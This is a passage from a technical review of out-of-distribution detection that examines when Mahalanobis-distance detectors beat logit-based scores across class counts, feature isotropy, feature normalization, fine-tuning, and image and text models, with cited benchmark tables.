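Linderman and colleagues' results avoid one of these problems because OpenOOD uses the same four far-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On these datasets, MD trails MSP by 1.7 points with ten classes and by 9.6 with 100. Crowding can't fully explain the larger gap, because RMD uses the same class means but loses less than half as much AUROC as MD between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and stays ahead of MSP on both.

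With 1,000 classes, MD leads MSP by 6.3 points on far-OOD images, but this comparison also switches to a transformer and different OOD sets. If the number of classes alone determined MD's lead, adding classes would have to hurt MD between 10 and 100 classes and help it between 100 and 1,000.

### Experiments that vary the number of classes

The best controlled experiment is in *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021). Huang and Li drew random subsets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 training images per class, and used the same OOD sets throughout. Their features came from a BiT ResNet-101 that had already learned all 1,000 classes, and they retrained only the final layer. MSP's average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

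Some of this rise could come from contaminated test sets, because the more classes the ID set has, the more objects in the OOD photographs count as ID. But the plant photographs are almost uncontaminated, and MSP's FPR95 on them still rose from 21.02% to 63.36%, so most of the rise there must have another cause.

The experiment doesn't separate the number of classes from their similarity. Fifty random ImageNet classes rarely include several breeds of terrier, while the full set has many. Huang and Li's detector, MOS, applies a separate softmax to each of eight groups of classes and adds an "others" option to each group. Its FPR95 on plants rose by only 4.76 points over the same range, so having many classes doesn't necessarily make a detector that uses the classifier's outputs much worse.

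They left MD out of this series but tested it with all 1,000 classes, where its average AUROC was 62.02%, against 79.29% for MSP. The low score was probably due to their version of MD, which combined several layers, rather than the number of classes. That version had an AUROC of 46.33% on plants, while Wang and colleagues reached 85.70% on the same plant photographs using only the final features of the same pretrained network. When Wang and colleagues added earlier layers, their average over four OOD sets fell from 86.62% to 56%.

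Smaller experiments provide little evidence about MD. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tests a detector that measures how well a second network can reconstruct the features. It reports that the detector was robust to the number of classes when training used 2, 4, 6 or 8 classes of CIFAR-10, and to the number of features in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

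*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared training on two classes with training on three, using recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. The Energy detector did significantly better with two classes on one dataset and with three on another, and a third dataset showed no significant differences. None of the significant differences involved a distance-based detector.

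Changing the labels while keeping the images would be a cleaner test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with its usual 100 labels and with 20 coarser ones. But they mainly report which detectors tie for first place. MD++ rarely did on their small datasets, so the rankings don't show how the number of labels changes its lead over MSP. Coarser labels also change the shape of the classes. "Aquatic mammals", for example, combines beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales, which a single Gaussian may fit poorly.

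Testing MD with different numbers of classes would take little compute. Huang and Li kept the features fixed, so anyone could repeat their experiment with MD by leaving out the unused classes and recomputing the class means and shared covariance from the remaining images. Comparing 50 random classes with 50 dog breeds would then separate the effect of how similar the classes are from the effect of how many there are.

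## Does it matter how evenly features spread over directions?

Uneven spread has no direct effect on the Mahalanobis distance (MD), because MD divides by the variance in each direction and so undoes any stretching of the feature space. Uneven spread does affect the nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, which doesn't correct for it. That may be why kNN does badly on some ViTs where MD does well.

Janiak and colleagues nevertheless found that a number computed partly from the unevenness of the ID features correlates with how well MD works on different transformers. The number may help in choosing a network, but unevenness itself can't cause exact MD to succeed or fail.

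### How to measure evenness

Features are isotropic if they have the same variance in every direction. To measure how far a network departs from this, researchers compute the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_D$, which are the variances along $D$ perpendicular directions. Janiak and colleagues summarize them in several ways, including:

- the effective rank, $\sum_i\lambda_i/\lambda_1$, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance
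- the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$
- the spectral slope, which is the slope $s$ of the straight line that best fits $\log\lambda_i$ against $i$

When features vary equally in all directions, the first two measures equal $D$ and the slope is zero. The three measures can disagree when the features are uneven, as these artificial examples with 768 directions show.

| Variances | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Slope |
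|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| One of 100, the others 1 | 8.7 | 70 | −0.00005 |
| Each 1% smaller than the one before | 100 | 199 | −0.010 |

A single dominant direction lowers the effective rank to below nine but hardly changes the slope. A claim that one network is "more isotropic" than another therefore means little unless it names the measure. It also matters whether the measure describes the shared covariance or the global covariance of all features together.

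### Why stretching the features doesn't change MD

Multiply every feature vector by the same invertible matrix $A$ and fit the detector again. The class means become $A\mu_c$ and the shared covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the new distance is

$$(Az-A\mu_c)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Az-A\mu_c)$$
$$=(z-\mu_c)^\top A^\top A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A(z-\mu_c)=\text{MD}_c(z)$$

The same two lines apply to the global Gaussian, so the relative distance (RMD) doesn't change either.

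Choosing $A=\Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens the features of any network, so their shared covariance has variance 1 in every direction. Another choice of $A$ could put almost all the variance into one direction. Every image, ID or OOD, has the same MD in both cases, so the AUROC and FPR95 are also the same. MD detection depends on how far OOD features lie from the class means in units of the ID spread.

Experiments that drop directions in order of variance don't contradict this. Dropping directions changes the score, and the order depends on the coordinates. After whitening, all directions have the same variance, so there is no order.

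The proof holds only for an exact inverse of the covariance matrix, so evenness does matter if a programmer adds a constant to every variance. If the constant is 0.1% of the largest variance in the last row of the table above, the 80 directions with the least variance lose more than half their weight in MD, while those with the most variance keep almost all of theirs. With isotropic features, the same constant would lower every weight by 0.1% and leave the ranking of images unchanged.

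Rounding errors do harm only when the spectrum is much steeper. The largest variance in that row is about 2,200 times the smallest, which is no problem for 32-bit numbers, since they have about seven significant digits. If each variance were 3% smaller than the one before, the ratio would exceed ten billion and the computed inverse could be badly wrong.

Whitening can also hurt if the covariance comes from the wrong images. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tested an anomaly detector on the ResNet-18 features of sparrow photographs mixed with 15 other birds, such as pelicans and hummingbirds. The covariance came from data that included the anomalies, and whitening lowered the detector's AUROC from 98.0% to 88.2%.

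If a share $p$ of the images deviates by the same large amount along one direction, these images inflate the variance in that direction, and their squared distance from the mean can't exceed $(1-p)/p$ however far out they lie. The limit is 99 when 1% of the images deviate and 19 when 5% do. The OOD detectors compared here avoid this problem because they estimate the covariance from ID training images alone.

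### Size and stretch

Janiak and colleagues explain MD's behaviour by splitting the score into two factors. With $r=z-\mu_c$ as the deviation from a class mean, one can write

$$\text{MD}_c(z)=\underbrace{\lVert r\rVert^2}_{\text{size}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}}_{\text{stretch}}$$

Size is the squared Euclidean distance from the class mean. Stretch is the average of the inverse variances $1/\lambda_d$, weighted by each direction's share of the squared deviation. Stretch is large when the deviation lies along directions in which ID features vary little.

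In the earlier two-feature example, the points $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ both have a size of 9 relative to the first class mean. Their MDs of 2.25 and 36 differ only because their stretches are 0.25 and 4.

If the features are isotropic within classes, the stretch is the same for every input, and MD ranks images exactly as Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean does. The more uneven the features, the more the two rankings can differ. Unevenness therefore determines how much a detector loses by ignoring variance, but not how well MD does. A linear map can also shift any amount between Euclidean distance and the stretch, since only their product, MD, stays fixed.

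### Nearest neighbours and the augreg ViTs

The kNN score has nothing like the stretch factor, so it can miss OOD images that deviate mainly in directions with little ID variance.

This fits the results on the augreg ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining, on which Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 25.7% for MD and 54.3% for kNN. MD++ scales the features to unit length, as kNN does, and had an FPR95 of 28.3%, so the scaling isn't the main reason for the gap. The two remaining differences are that kNN doesn't divide by the variances and that it compares an image with individual training images instead of class means. Attributing the gap to the first difference is an inference from the scores, and measuring the spectrum alone couldn't confirm it. A better test would compare MD with the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean on this network, since these differ only in the division by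 variance.

Janiak and colleagues show that not all pretrained transformers have this gap. All six networks in this table were trained on a larger labelled dataset before ImageNet-1k. The figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD sets.

| Network | kNN | MD | MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| augreg ViT-B/16 | 47.7 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| augreg ViT-L/16 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 28.2 |
| DeiT3-B | 37.0 | 37.6 | 35.6 |
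| DeiT3-L | 35.9 | 36.6 | 34.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 27.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 27.1 |

On DeiT3 and CLIP, kNN does about as well as plain MD. The two augreg ViTs account for well over half of MD's total lead over kNN on the twelve transformers in their main comparison. (Their figures for these ViTs need some caution. They report an ImageNet accuracy of 78.5% for the base-size one, six points below the 84.5% that Müller and Hein report, so they may have prepared the images differently.)

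Yang and colleagues blame the number of dimensions instead. In their plots, kNN distances separate ID from OOD images on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 but bunch together on a ViT-B/16. They connect this bunching with the hubness described earlier.

If they are right, isotropic features would be bad for kNN. The squared distance between two random points from an isotropic Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 45% of its mean in 10 dimensions but only 5% in 768, where the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the rest. Uneven features vary mostly in a few directions, so some points stay much closer than others. This helps kNN if those directions also separate OOD images from ID ones, and hurts it if they don't. We therefore can't predict how well kNN will do just from how even the features are.

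### Cosine distance in language models

Isotropy has also been used to explain results on text. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested detectors on the sentence embeddings of large language models and found that a simple cosine distance worked exceptionally well. Without fine-tuning, models of every size detected far-OOD texts almost perfectly, but only the largest, with 65 billion parameters, did satisfactorily on near-OOD texts. The paper attributes the success of cosine distance to the isotropy of these models' embeddings, which don't crowd into a narrow cone of similar directions as those of older BERT-family models do.

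However, a narrow cone is different from uneven variance. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that earlier measures of isotropy are inaccurate and proposes one that ignores the embeddings' mean, overall scale and rotation. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes the same distinction and measures average cosine similarity and IsoScore separately.

Average cosine similarity can be a poor measure of how evenly variance is spread over directions. If every embedding is one fixed vector plus isotropic noise a third as long, the average is about 0.9, even though the variance is the same in every direction. The average can also be about zero when all the variance is in one direction, which happens if the embeddings lie on a line through the origin, half on each side.

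A cone needn't harm detection either. When a large fixed vector dominates the embeddings, scaling them to unit length shrinks the differences between them by nearly the same factor. Cosine and kNN distances then rank inputs almost as they would without the fixed vector, apart from the effect of differences along that vector. MD removes the fixed vector when it subtracts the class mean. So even if the larger language models have wider cones, that alone doesn't explain why cosine distance works on them.

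*IsoScore* also disputes the idea that isotropy is always desirable. It suggests that making embeddings less isotropic could improve language models.

*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) applies whitening itself to the internal activations of two open-weight language models to detect text that breaks an organization's rules. The table gives F1 scores in percent, where higher is better. F1 combines the share of violations that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

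| Score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| kNN | 78.5 | 66.2 |
| Energy | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.2 | 65.8 |

The 15-point gap on Qwen must come from something other than making the activations isotropic. The squared Euclidean length of a centred and fully whitened vector is its squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) from the mean, so exact whitening can't beat exact MD fitted to the same data.

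The paper's method also reduces the number of dimensions, which is a likely reason. One of the paper's tests used only 100 samples per category. A covariance matrix estimated from 100 samples has variance in at most 99 directions, far fewer than the number of dimensions in such models' activations, so the full matrix has no inverse. Plain MD then needs some form of regularization, and the invariance no longer holds.

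### A predictor computed from ID features

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that predict how well MD will work. They computed about ten summaries of the eigenvalues, including the three above, for each of the global covariance, the shared covariance and the covariance of the class means. They also measured how many dimensions the features occupy locally, and compared all these numbers with FPR95 on their transformers.

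RMD's performance correlated most strongly with the shared covariance. The performance of the distance to a single global Gaussian correlated mainly with the global covariance and the spread of the class means. MD's correlations fell between these two patterns.

The best simple predictor for all three combined the spectral slope of the shared covariance with the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID estimates how many directions the data fill near a given point. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball occupies three-dimensional space, but near any point on it the paper has only two dimensions. If $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ are the distances from a feature vector $z$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

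$$m_k(z)=-\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

If the neighbours fill $m$ dimensions evenly, the share of them within distance $r$ is $(r/r_k)^m$, so $-\log(r_j/r_k)$ averages about $1/m$ and the formula recovers $m$. With 50 neighbours, it gives 1.06 for distances of 1, 2, 3 and so on, as along a line, and 2.12 for distances of $1, \sqrt{2}, \sqrt{3}$ and so on, as in a plane.

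Janiak and colleagues average this estimate over the dataset with $k=50$ and multiply it by the size of the slope to get $m|s|$. Networks with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95, whether the score was MD, RMD or the distance to the global Gaussian. In their ICML 2026 slides, Janiak and colleagues give the correlation as about −0.85. It is probably negative because they used the slope itself, which is negative, instead of its size. Their plots show "slope × LID" as values near −0.1, where a value closer to zero means a lower $m|s|$.

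The correlation is strong, but it probably overstates how good the predictor is. Janiak and colleagues chose the product after comparing dozens of candidate numbers, and a predictor chosen that way tends to do less well on new data. Many of their networks are also closely related, such as versions of EVA02 that differ only in size or fine-tuning, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated networks would.

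### Why the slope can't be the cause

Janiak and colleagues interpret the product as a trade-off. They argue that detection requires compact classes when the data fill few directions locally, but can work with looser classes when the data fill many. The correlation doesn't quite match this account. In a trade-off, a high value of one factor would make up for a low value of the other, but here a lower product goes with better detection, whichever factor lowers it.

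The slope measures how unevenly a class spreads over directions, not how compact it is. If every deviation from the class means becomes ten times smaller, each $\log\lambda_i$ falls by the same amount, so the slope stays the same.

The slope cannot directly affect how well MD works, because MD is invariant to whitening. Whitening sets the slope, and therefore $m|s|$, to zero on every network. The predictor then implies that MD should work equally well on all networks, but the MD of every image is the same as before. The slope can therefore only be a proxy for something else that differs between the networks. This may be the training recipe, which shapes both the spectrum and where OOD images land, or varying feature length, which can add variance along a few directions. Regularizing the covariance would also link the slope to MD's performance, as in the example with the added constant.

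LID could in principle affect MD, because the true local dimension of a dataset doesn't change under an invertible linear map. A crumpled sheet, for example, is still two-dimensional after it is stretched. But the estimate of LID from 50 neighbours does change, because stretching changes which points are nearest. A predictor with the same value before and after whitening would be a better candidate for a cause.

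### Adjusting the lengths of features

Because linear maps can't change MD, anyone who wants to improve it by transforming the features needs a nonlinear map. Janiak and colleagues propose radial scaling, which changes the length of each feature vector but not its direction:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}$$

The new length is $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0$, the detector is plain MD. With $\beta=1$, all vectors have length 1, which gives MD++. Values in between normalize the vectors partially. If one vector is twice as long as another, $\beta=0.5$ reduces the ratio of their lengths to 1.41, $\beta=-1$ raises it to 4, and $\beta=2$ makes the longer vector half as long as the other.

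The best amount of normalization differed widely between networks and OOD sets. In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, the 2025 version of the work, Janiak and colleagues trained a regression on other OOD sets to predict it. For MD, the predictions were off by 0.72 on average, which is most of the distance between no normalization and full normalization.

The 2026 rule uses only ID data. It computes $m|s|$ for a range of $\beta$ values and picks a turning point of the resulting curve. This turning point is often a maximum, but when Janiak and colleagues compared different networks, lower values of $m|s|$ correlated with better detection. The rule therefore doesn't follow from the correlation and has to be justified by its results.

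The table gives these results as average FPR95 in percent for the twelve transformers.

| Choice of β | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MD) | 58.9 | 22.7 | 37.2 |
| 1 (MD++) | 59.0 | 20.6 | 36.0 |
| Chosen from ID data | 57.8 | 20.2 | 35.3 |

The chosen exponent beats MD++ by 0.7 points. Most of this gain comes from the two pretrained augreg ViTs, where full normalization hurts and the chosen exponent does about as well as plain MD. The chosen exponent beats both plain MD and MD++ on seven of the twelve networks, by at most 1.4 points. For RMD, the averages are 37.2% without normalization, 36.1% with full normalization and 35.8% with the chosen exponent.

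When Janiak and colleagues include nine more networks, some of them not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the benefit over MD++ shrinks to 0.4 points (37.2%, against 37.6% for MD++). On the large EVA02, the chosen exponent does worse than both alternatives, with 40.2% against 37.0% for MD and 37.8% for MD++.

Radial scaling changes MD, so these experiments show that feature lengths affect detection. It is unclear whether the slope does too, because scaling the lengths also changes the class means, the fit of the shared covariance and the positions of the OOD features.

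They also suggest a limit to what lengths can explain. In the 2025 version, the same twelve transformers average 33.9% with the best exponents, which were found using the OOD images themselves. That is only 3.3 points below plain MD. The differences between networks hardly change, with a range of 25.3% to 45.7% for plain MD and 22.9% to 44.5% with the best exponents. If unsuitable lengths were the main reason MD does better on some of these networks than on others, correcting them should have brought the networks closer together. The twelve don't include SwinV2-B or the augreg2 ViT, on which normalization helped most in Müller and Hein's tests, so lengths could matter more elsewhere.

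## Does the advantage survive without fine-tuning, without labels and outside images?

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) usually doesn't do well on features from pretraining alone. On most pretrained image networks, it detects near-OOD images far better after fine-tuning on the ID classes. MD depends least on fine-tuning when the network was pretrained on images without labels, as DINOv2 and DINOv3 were.

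Without fine-tuning, a language model's features separate texts from different domains almost perfectly, but they are much worse for detecting a new topic within the same domain. On DNA sequences, Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance with or without fine-tuning.

### Image networks before and after fine-tuning

A frozen network keeps its pretrained weights, though the detector still needs the ID training images. Ren and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned networks on the two CIFAR pairs. The figures are AUROC in percent.

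| Network | ID set | MD, frozen | RMD, frozen | MD, fine-tuned | RMD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 67.19 | 79.91 | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 84.88 | 89.73 | 99.87 | 98.82 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 81.37 | 84.60 | 81.37 | 84.60 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 86.70 | 89.87 | 94.57 | 94.94 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 71.40 | 81.83 | – | – |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 83.57 | 91.19 | – | – |

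With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, MD scores lower on the frozen ViT than the 74.91% it reached on a Wide ResNet trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the ViT raises MD by 27 points and RMD by 13, so RMD goes from leading MD by almost 13 points to trailing it by about one.

The BiT figures for CIFAR-100 are identical to two decimals before and after fine-tuning. This is probably a reporting error, since fine-tuning the same network on CIFAR-10 raised MD's score by almost 8 points. The figures more likely belong to the fine-tuned network, because Fort and colleagues measured 81.7% for MD on a fine-tuned BiT of the same size and nearly the same accuracy. If so, the frozen BiT's result on CIFAR-100 is unknown. Ren and colleagues rank BiT as the best of their three frozen networks on this pair, but that ranking depends on the doubtful frozen figures.

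Müller and Hein also computed MD on ImageNet for the 27 pretrained ViT-B/16 checkpoints of their 2024 study before fine-tuning. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent, and its fine-tuned columns use the lower of the two learning rates.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Checkpoints | NINCO, frozen | NINCO, fine-tuned | Synthetic, frozen | Synthetic, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 51.1 | 33.4 | 74.3 | 0.1 |
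| 0.03 | 13 | 70.2 | 36.4 | 93.5 | 24.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the results on NINCO range from 38.6% to 86.8%, and all seven checkpoints below 50% had the higher weight decay. Pretraining without dropout also helped, by about 12 points at the higher weight decay and 16 at the lower. Fine-tuning removes most of these differences, shrinking the gap between the two levels of weight decay from 19 points to 3.

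MD still works well on the best frozen checkpoints. On four of them, it misses fewer NINCO images than MaxLogit does on any of the 54 fine-tuned versions. So pretraining can be enough for MD to beat a logit-based score on natural images, but only with the right settings.

Every frozen checkpoint fails on at least 11 of the 17 sets of synthetic images. Gentle fine-tuning with the higher weight decay removes nearly all of these failures, so Müller and Hein's suggestion that it preserves a structure from pretraining can't be the full explanation.

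### Frozen networks with logits

Janiak and colleagues report MaxLogit results for four transformers that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Such models normally have no logits for the ImageNet-1k classes, but these four reach ImageNet accuracies of 80% to 85%, so their logits probably come from a linear layer trained on the frozen features. The next table compares them with related models that were fine-tuned. It gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD sets. BEiTv2, like EVA02, was first trained with masked image modelling.

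| Network | Labels that trained the backbone | MaxLogit | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | none | 32.8 | 33.8 | 41.4 |
| EVA02-B | none | 39.5 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| EVA02-B | ImageNet-21k | 34.3 | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA02-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 58.9 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| BEiTv2-B | ImageNet-21k | 25.8 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| BEiTv2-B | ImageNet-1k | 50.7 | 40.2 | 39.1 |

MaxLogit beats MD and RMD on all four networks that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, though it beats MD on DINOv2 by only one point. On the EVA02 trained on ImageNet-21k labels, MD trails MaxLogit by 22 points. After that network is fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, MD leads by 18 points. MD improves by 16 points and MaxLogit gets worse by 25, so MaxLogit's decline accounts for most of the reversal.

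This suggests that MD's advantage on pretrained transformers comes partly from fine-tuning. However, the evidence comes from only four networks, and a linear layer on frozen features may give unusually good logits for detection.

RMD improves on MD most on frozen networks, because it cancels variation that all the ID classes share, and frozen networks have more of it. RMD's average FPR95 is 9 to 20 points lower than MD's on four of the five networks without ImageNet-1k fine-tuning, but the average improvement across the 17 fine-tuned networks is only 0.6 points.

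The large gains extend to far-OOD images, where RMD often does worse than MD on fine-tuned networks. On the EVA02 model trained with ImageNet-21k labels, RMD cuts FPR95 from 52.7% to 22.5% on OpenImage-O and from 30.8% to 10.6% on plants.

DINOv2 is the exception. It learned without labels and had no fine-tuning, but MD's 33.8% on it is the fourth-best MD result among the 22 networks. RMD makes detection on DINOv2 worse, raising the FPR95 on NINCO from 42.4% to 57.7%. This may be because the distance RMD subtracts is itself a good detector on DINOv2.

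### One Gaussian and no labels

The marginal distance is measured to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID features, so it needs no labels, but it did badly on near-OOD images with a Wide ResNet. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested it on newer frozen networks. Most of their image results come from three generations of DINO, with DINOv3 in small, base and large sizes.

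They compare it with a detector of their own, ReSCOPED, which looks at the density of ID features near the input instead of fitting one shape to all of them. ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, on the frozen features. Such a model estimates $s(z)=\nabla_z\log p(z)$, the direction in which the density $p$ of ID features rises fastest. The detector then computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\text{tr}\,\nabla_z s(z)}$$

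and treats the input as unfamiliar if this value is rare among the ID training features, whether it is too high or too low.

The two detectors rank inputs identically if the features follow a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in each of $D$ directions. Then $s(z)=-z$ and the denominator equals $D$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/D$, which is the marginal distance divided by $D$ and averages 1 for ID inputs. For other feature distributions, the rankings can differ.

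The table compares them on frozen DINOv3 networks and gives AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k.

| Network | Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 vs NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | Marginal distance | 86.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| | ReSCOPED | 86.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| DINOv3 base | Marginal distance | 92.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
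| | ReSCOPED | 91.9 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| DINOv3 large | Marginal distance | 97.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| | ReSCOPED | 96.9 | 85.5 | 91.0 |

Both detectors improve with network size on all three tasks. On the two ImageNet tasks, the average gap between them shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then to 0.5, with ReSCOPED ahead only on the middle network. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as pretrained models grow. The evidence for images is thin, since it comes from three sizes of one model family, and on CIFAR-10 the detectors already performed about equally well on the smallest network.

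Larger models don't help everywhere either. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and house numbers as the OOD set, the marginal distance's score falls slightly as DINOv3 grows, from 99.7% to 98.3%. Among the base-size networks, its score on house numbers rises from 76.1% with DINOv1 to 99.0% with DINOv3, but its best score on CIFAR-100 is 95.2%, with DINOv2.

### Does this overturn the earlier results?

Part of the apparent success comes from easy tests. Barkley and colleagues report that the marginal distance on the large DINOv3 averages 99.4% AUROC over nine pairs of datasets. Eight of those pairs involve house numbers or photographs of celebrities' faces, which are far-OOD for one another and for CIFAR. The near-OOD results in the table are lower, though 97.0% on CIFAR-100 images is far above the 83.8% that the marginal distance reached on the Wide ResNet.

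The hardest comparison is CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, on which the frozen ViT had failed. Barkley and colleagues report 94.3% for ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3, close to the 95.5% that Fort and colleagues reached with MD on a fine-tuned ViT-B/16. Barkley and colleagues give no Mahalanobis result for this pair. Fine-tuning still does better at the same model size, with MD reaching 98.0% on Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-L/16.

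The earlier finding still holds for an older type of network. Barkley and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels, and the marginal distance reached 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. Ren and colleagues had measured 84.9% for MD on their frozen ViT. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the newer networks.

These two figures also suggest that plain MD gains little from labels on a frozen network. If the class means lie close together compared with the spread of each class, the shared covariance is nearly the same as the global one, and MD is nearly the same as the marginal distance. RMD uses the remaining difference between the two distances, and it reached 89.7% on the frozen ViT.

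Labels may still help on ImageNet. With Müller and Hein's best frozen checkpoint, MD with class means had an AUROC of 92.4% on NINCO, compared with 90.8% for the marginal distance on the large DINOv3, even though the checkpoint is a smaller network and its detector had to cover 1,000 ID classes instead of 200. The comparison is loose because the ID sets differ and pretraining on ImageNet-21k had included most of NINCO's classes.

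Barkley and colleagues show that a frozen network can support a good image detector without labels. They compare their detectors mainly with generative models, many of which do poorly on near-OOD images. DiffPath, for example, reaches only 59.0% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They do not test whether distances beat logits, because they include no MSP or MaxLogit results on the same DINO features. They also leave out class-based MD on those features.

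### New domains and new topics in text

With fine-tuning, MD's advantage extends to text. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) got its best results by combining a fine-tuned transformer with MD, according to a literature review, *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024). The review also cites work in which MD was only slightly better than cosine distance, and concludes that MD has some advantage on transformers but no absolute lead.

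Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning matters as much for user requests as for images. When they used a frozen BERT to detect requests with unfamiliar intents, MD reached an AUROC of 75.5% and RMD reached 92.0%. After three passes of fine-tuning on the known intents, MD reached 97.9% and RMD reached 97.6%, both slightly above MSP.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The result depends on the kind of OOD text. The table gives AUROC in percent for three of the paper's nine pairs, where fine-tuning means ordinary classifier training.

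| ID texts | OOD texts | MD, frozen | MD, fine-tuned | kNN, frozen | kNN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a logic task | 100.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 99.0 | 96.1 | 98.8 | 95.1 |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 55.0 | 87.7 | 81.6 | 92.5 |

The frozen model detects OOD texts almost perfectly when they come from a different source than the familiar texts, but with MD it does barely better than chance when they come from the same source. The unfamiliar intents in the BERT test are also the same general kind of request as the familiar ones, so the two studies agree.

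Uppaal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the embeddings cluster. The frozen model puts each domain in one tight cluster, regardless of class. For the newsgroup posts, the class means lie 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post lies 4.3 degrees from its own class mean. After one pass of fine-tuning, the class means are about 91 degrees apart and a typical post is about 20 degrees from its own class mean. Texts on a new topic can then fall between the class clusters rather than inside a single shared cluster.

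The angle between two classes doesn't determine whether MD can separate them, since it would still separate classes a degree apart if their features varied little in that direction. MD's 55.0% on news shows that the familiar and unfamiliar topics overlap even after it divides by the variances.

Longer fine-tuning worsens detection of new domains. When Uppaal and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the newsgroup posts and then fine-tuned it, MD's AUROC on the logic task fell from 95.5% after one pass of fine-tuning to 91.9% after ten. They recommend stopping early as a compromise between accuracy and detection. On news from the same source, detection improved throughout fine-tuning.

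They also found that distances consistently beat MSP and Energy on the fine-tuned networks, so the advantage over logits does carry over to text. Which distance is best depends on the shift. MD did at least as well as kNN on every pair from different sources, but kNN won on news, by 27 points on the frozen model and 5 on the fine-tuned one. (Their news results for two different training losses are identical in every column, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

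One of the nine pairs consists of two collections of film reviews, both labelled positive or negative, so it isn't an OOD test under the class-based definition. The frozen model separates the two collections with an AUROC of 99.6%, which shows how sensitive it is to source and style. A detector that rejects every review from the second collection would be useless to someone who wants to classify film reviews.

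### Larger language models

Barkley and colleagues extended the test to Qwen3, a family of large language models. They averaged the features of all the words in a text and applied the same two label-free detectors. In the CLINC150 test, the texts are user requests, and the OOD inputs are requests with unfamiliar intents. In the SST test, the ID texts are film reviews and the OOD texts come from other collections. The figures are AUROC in percent.

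| Frozen model | CLINC150: marginal distance | ReSCOPED | SST: marginal distance | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

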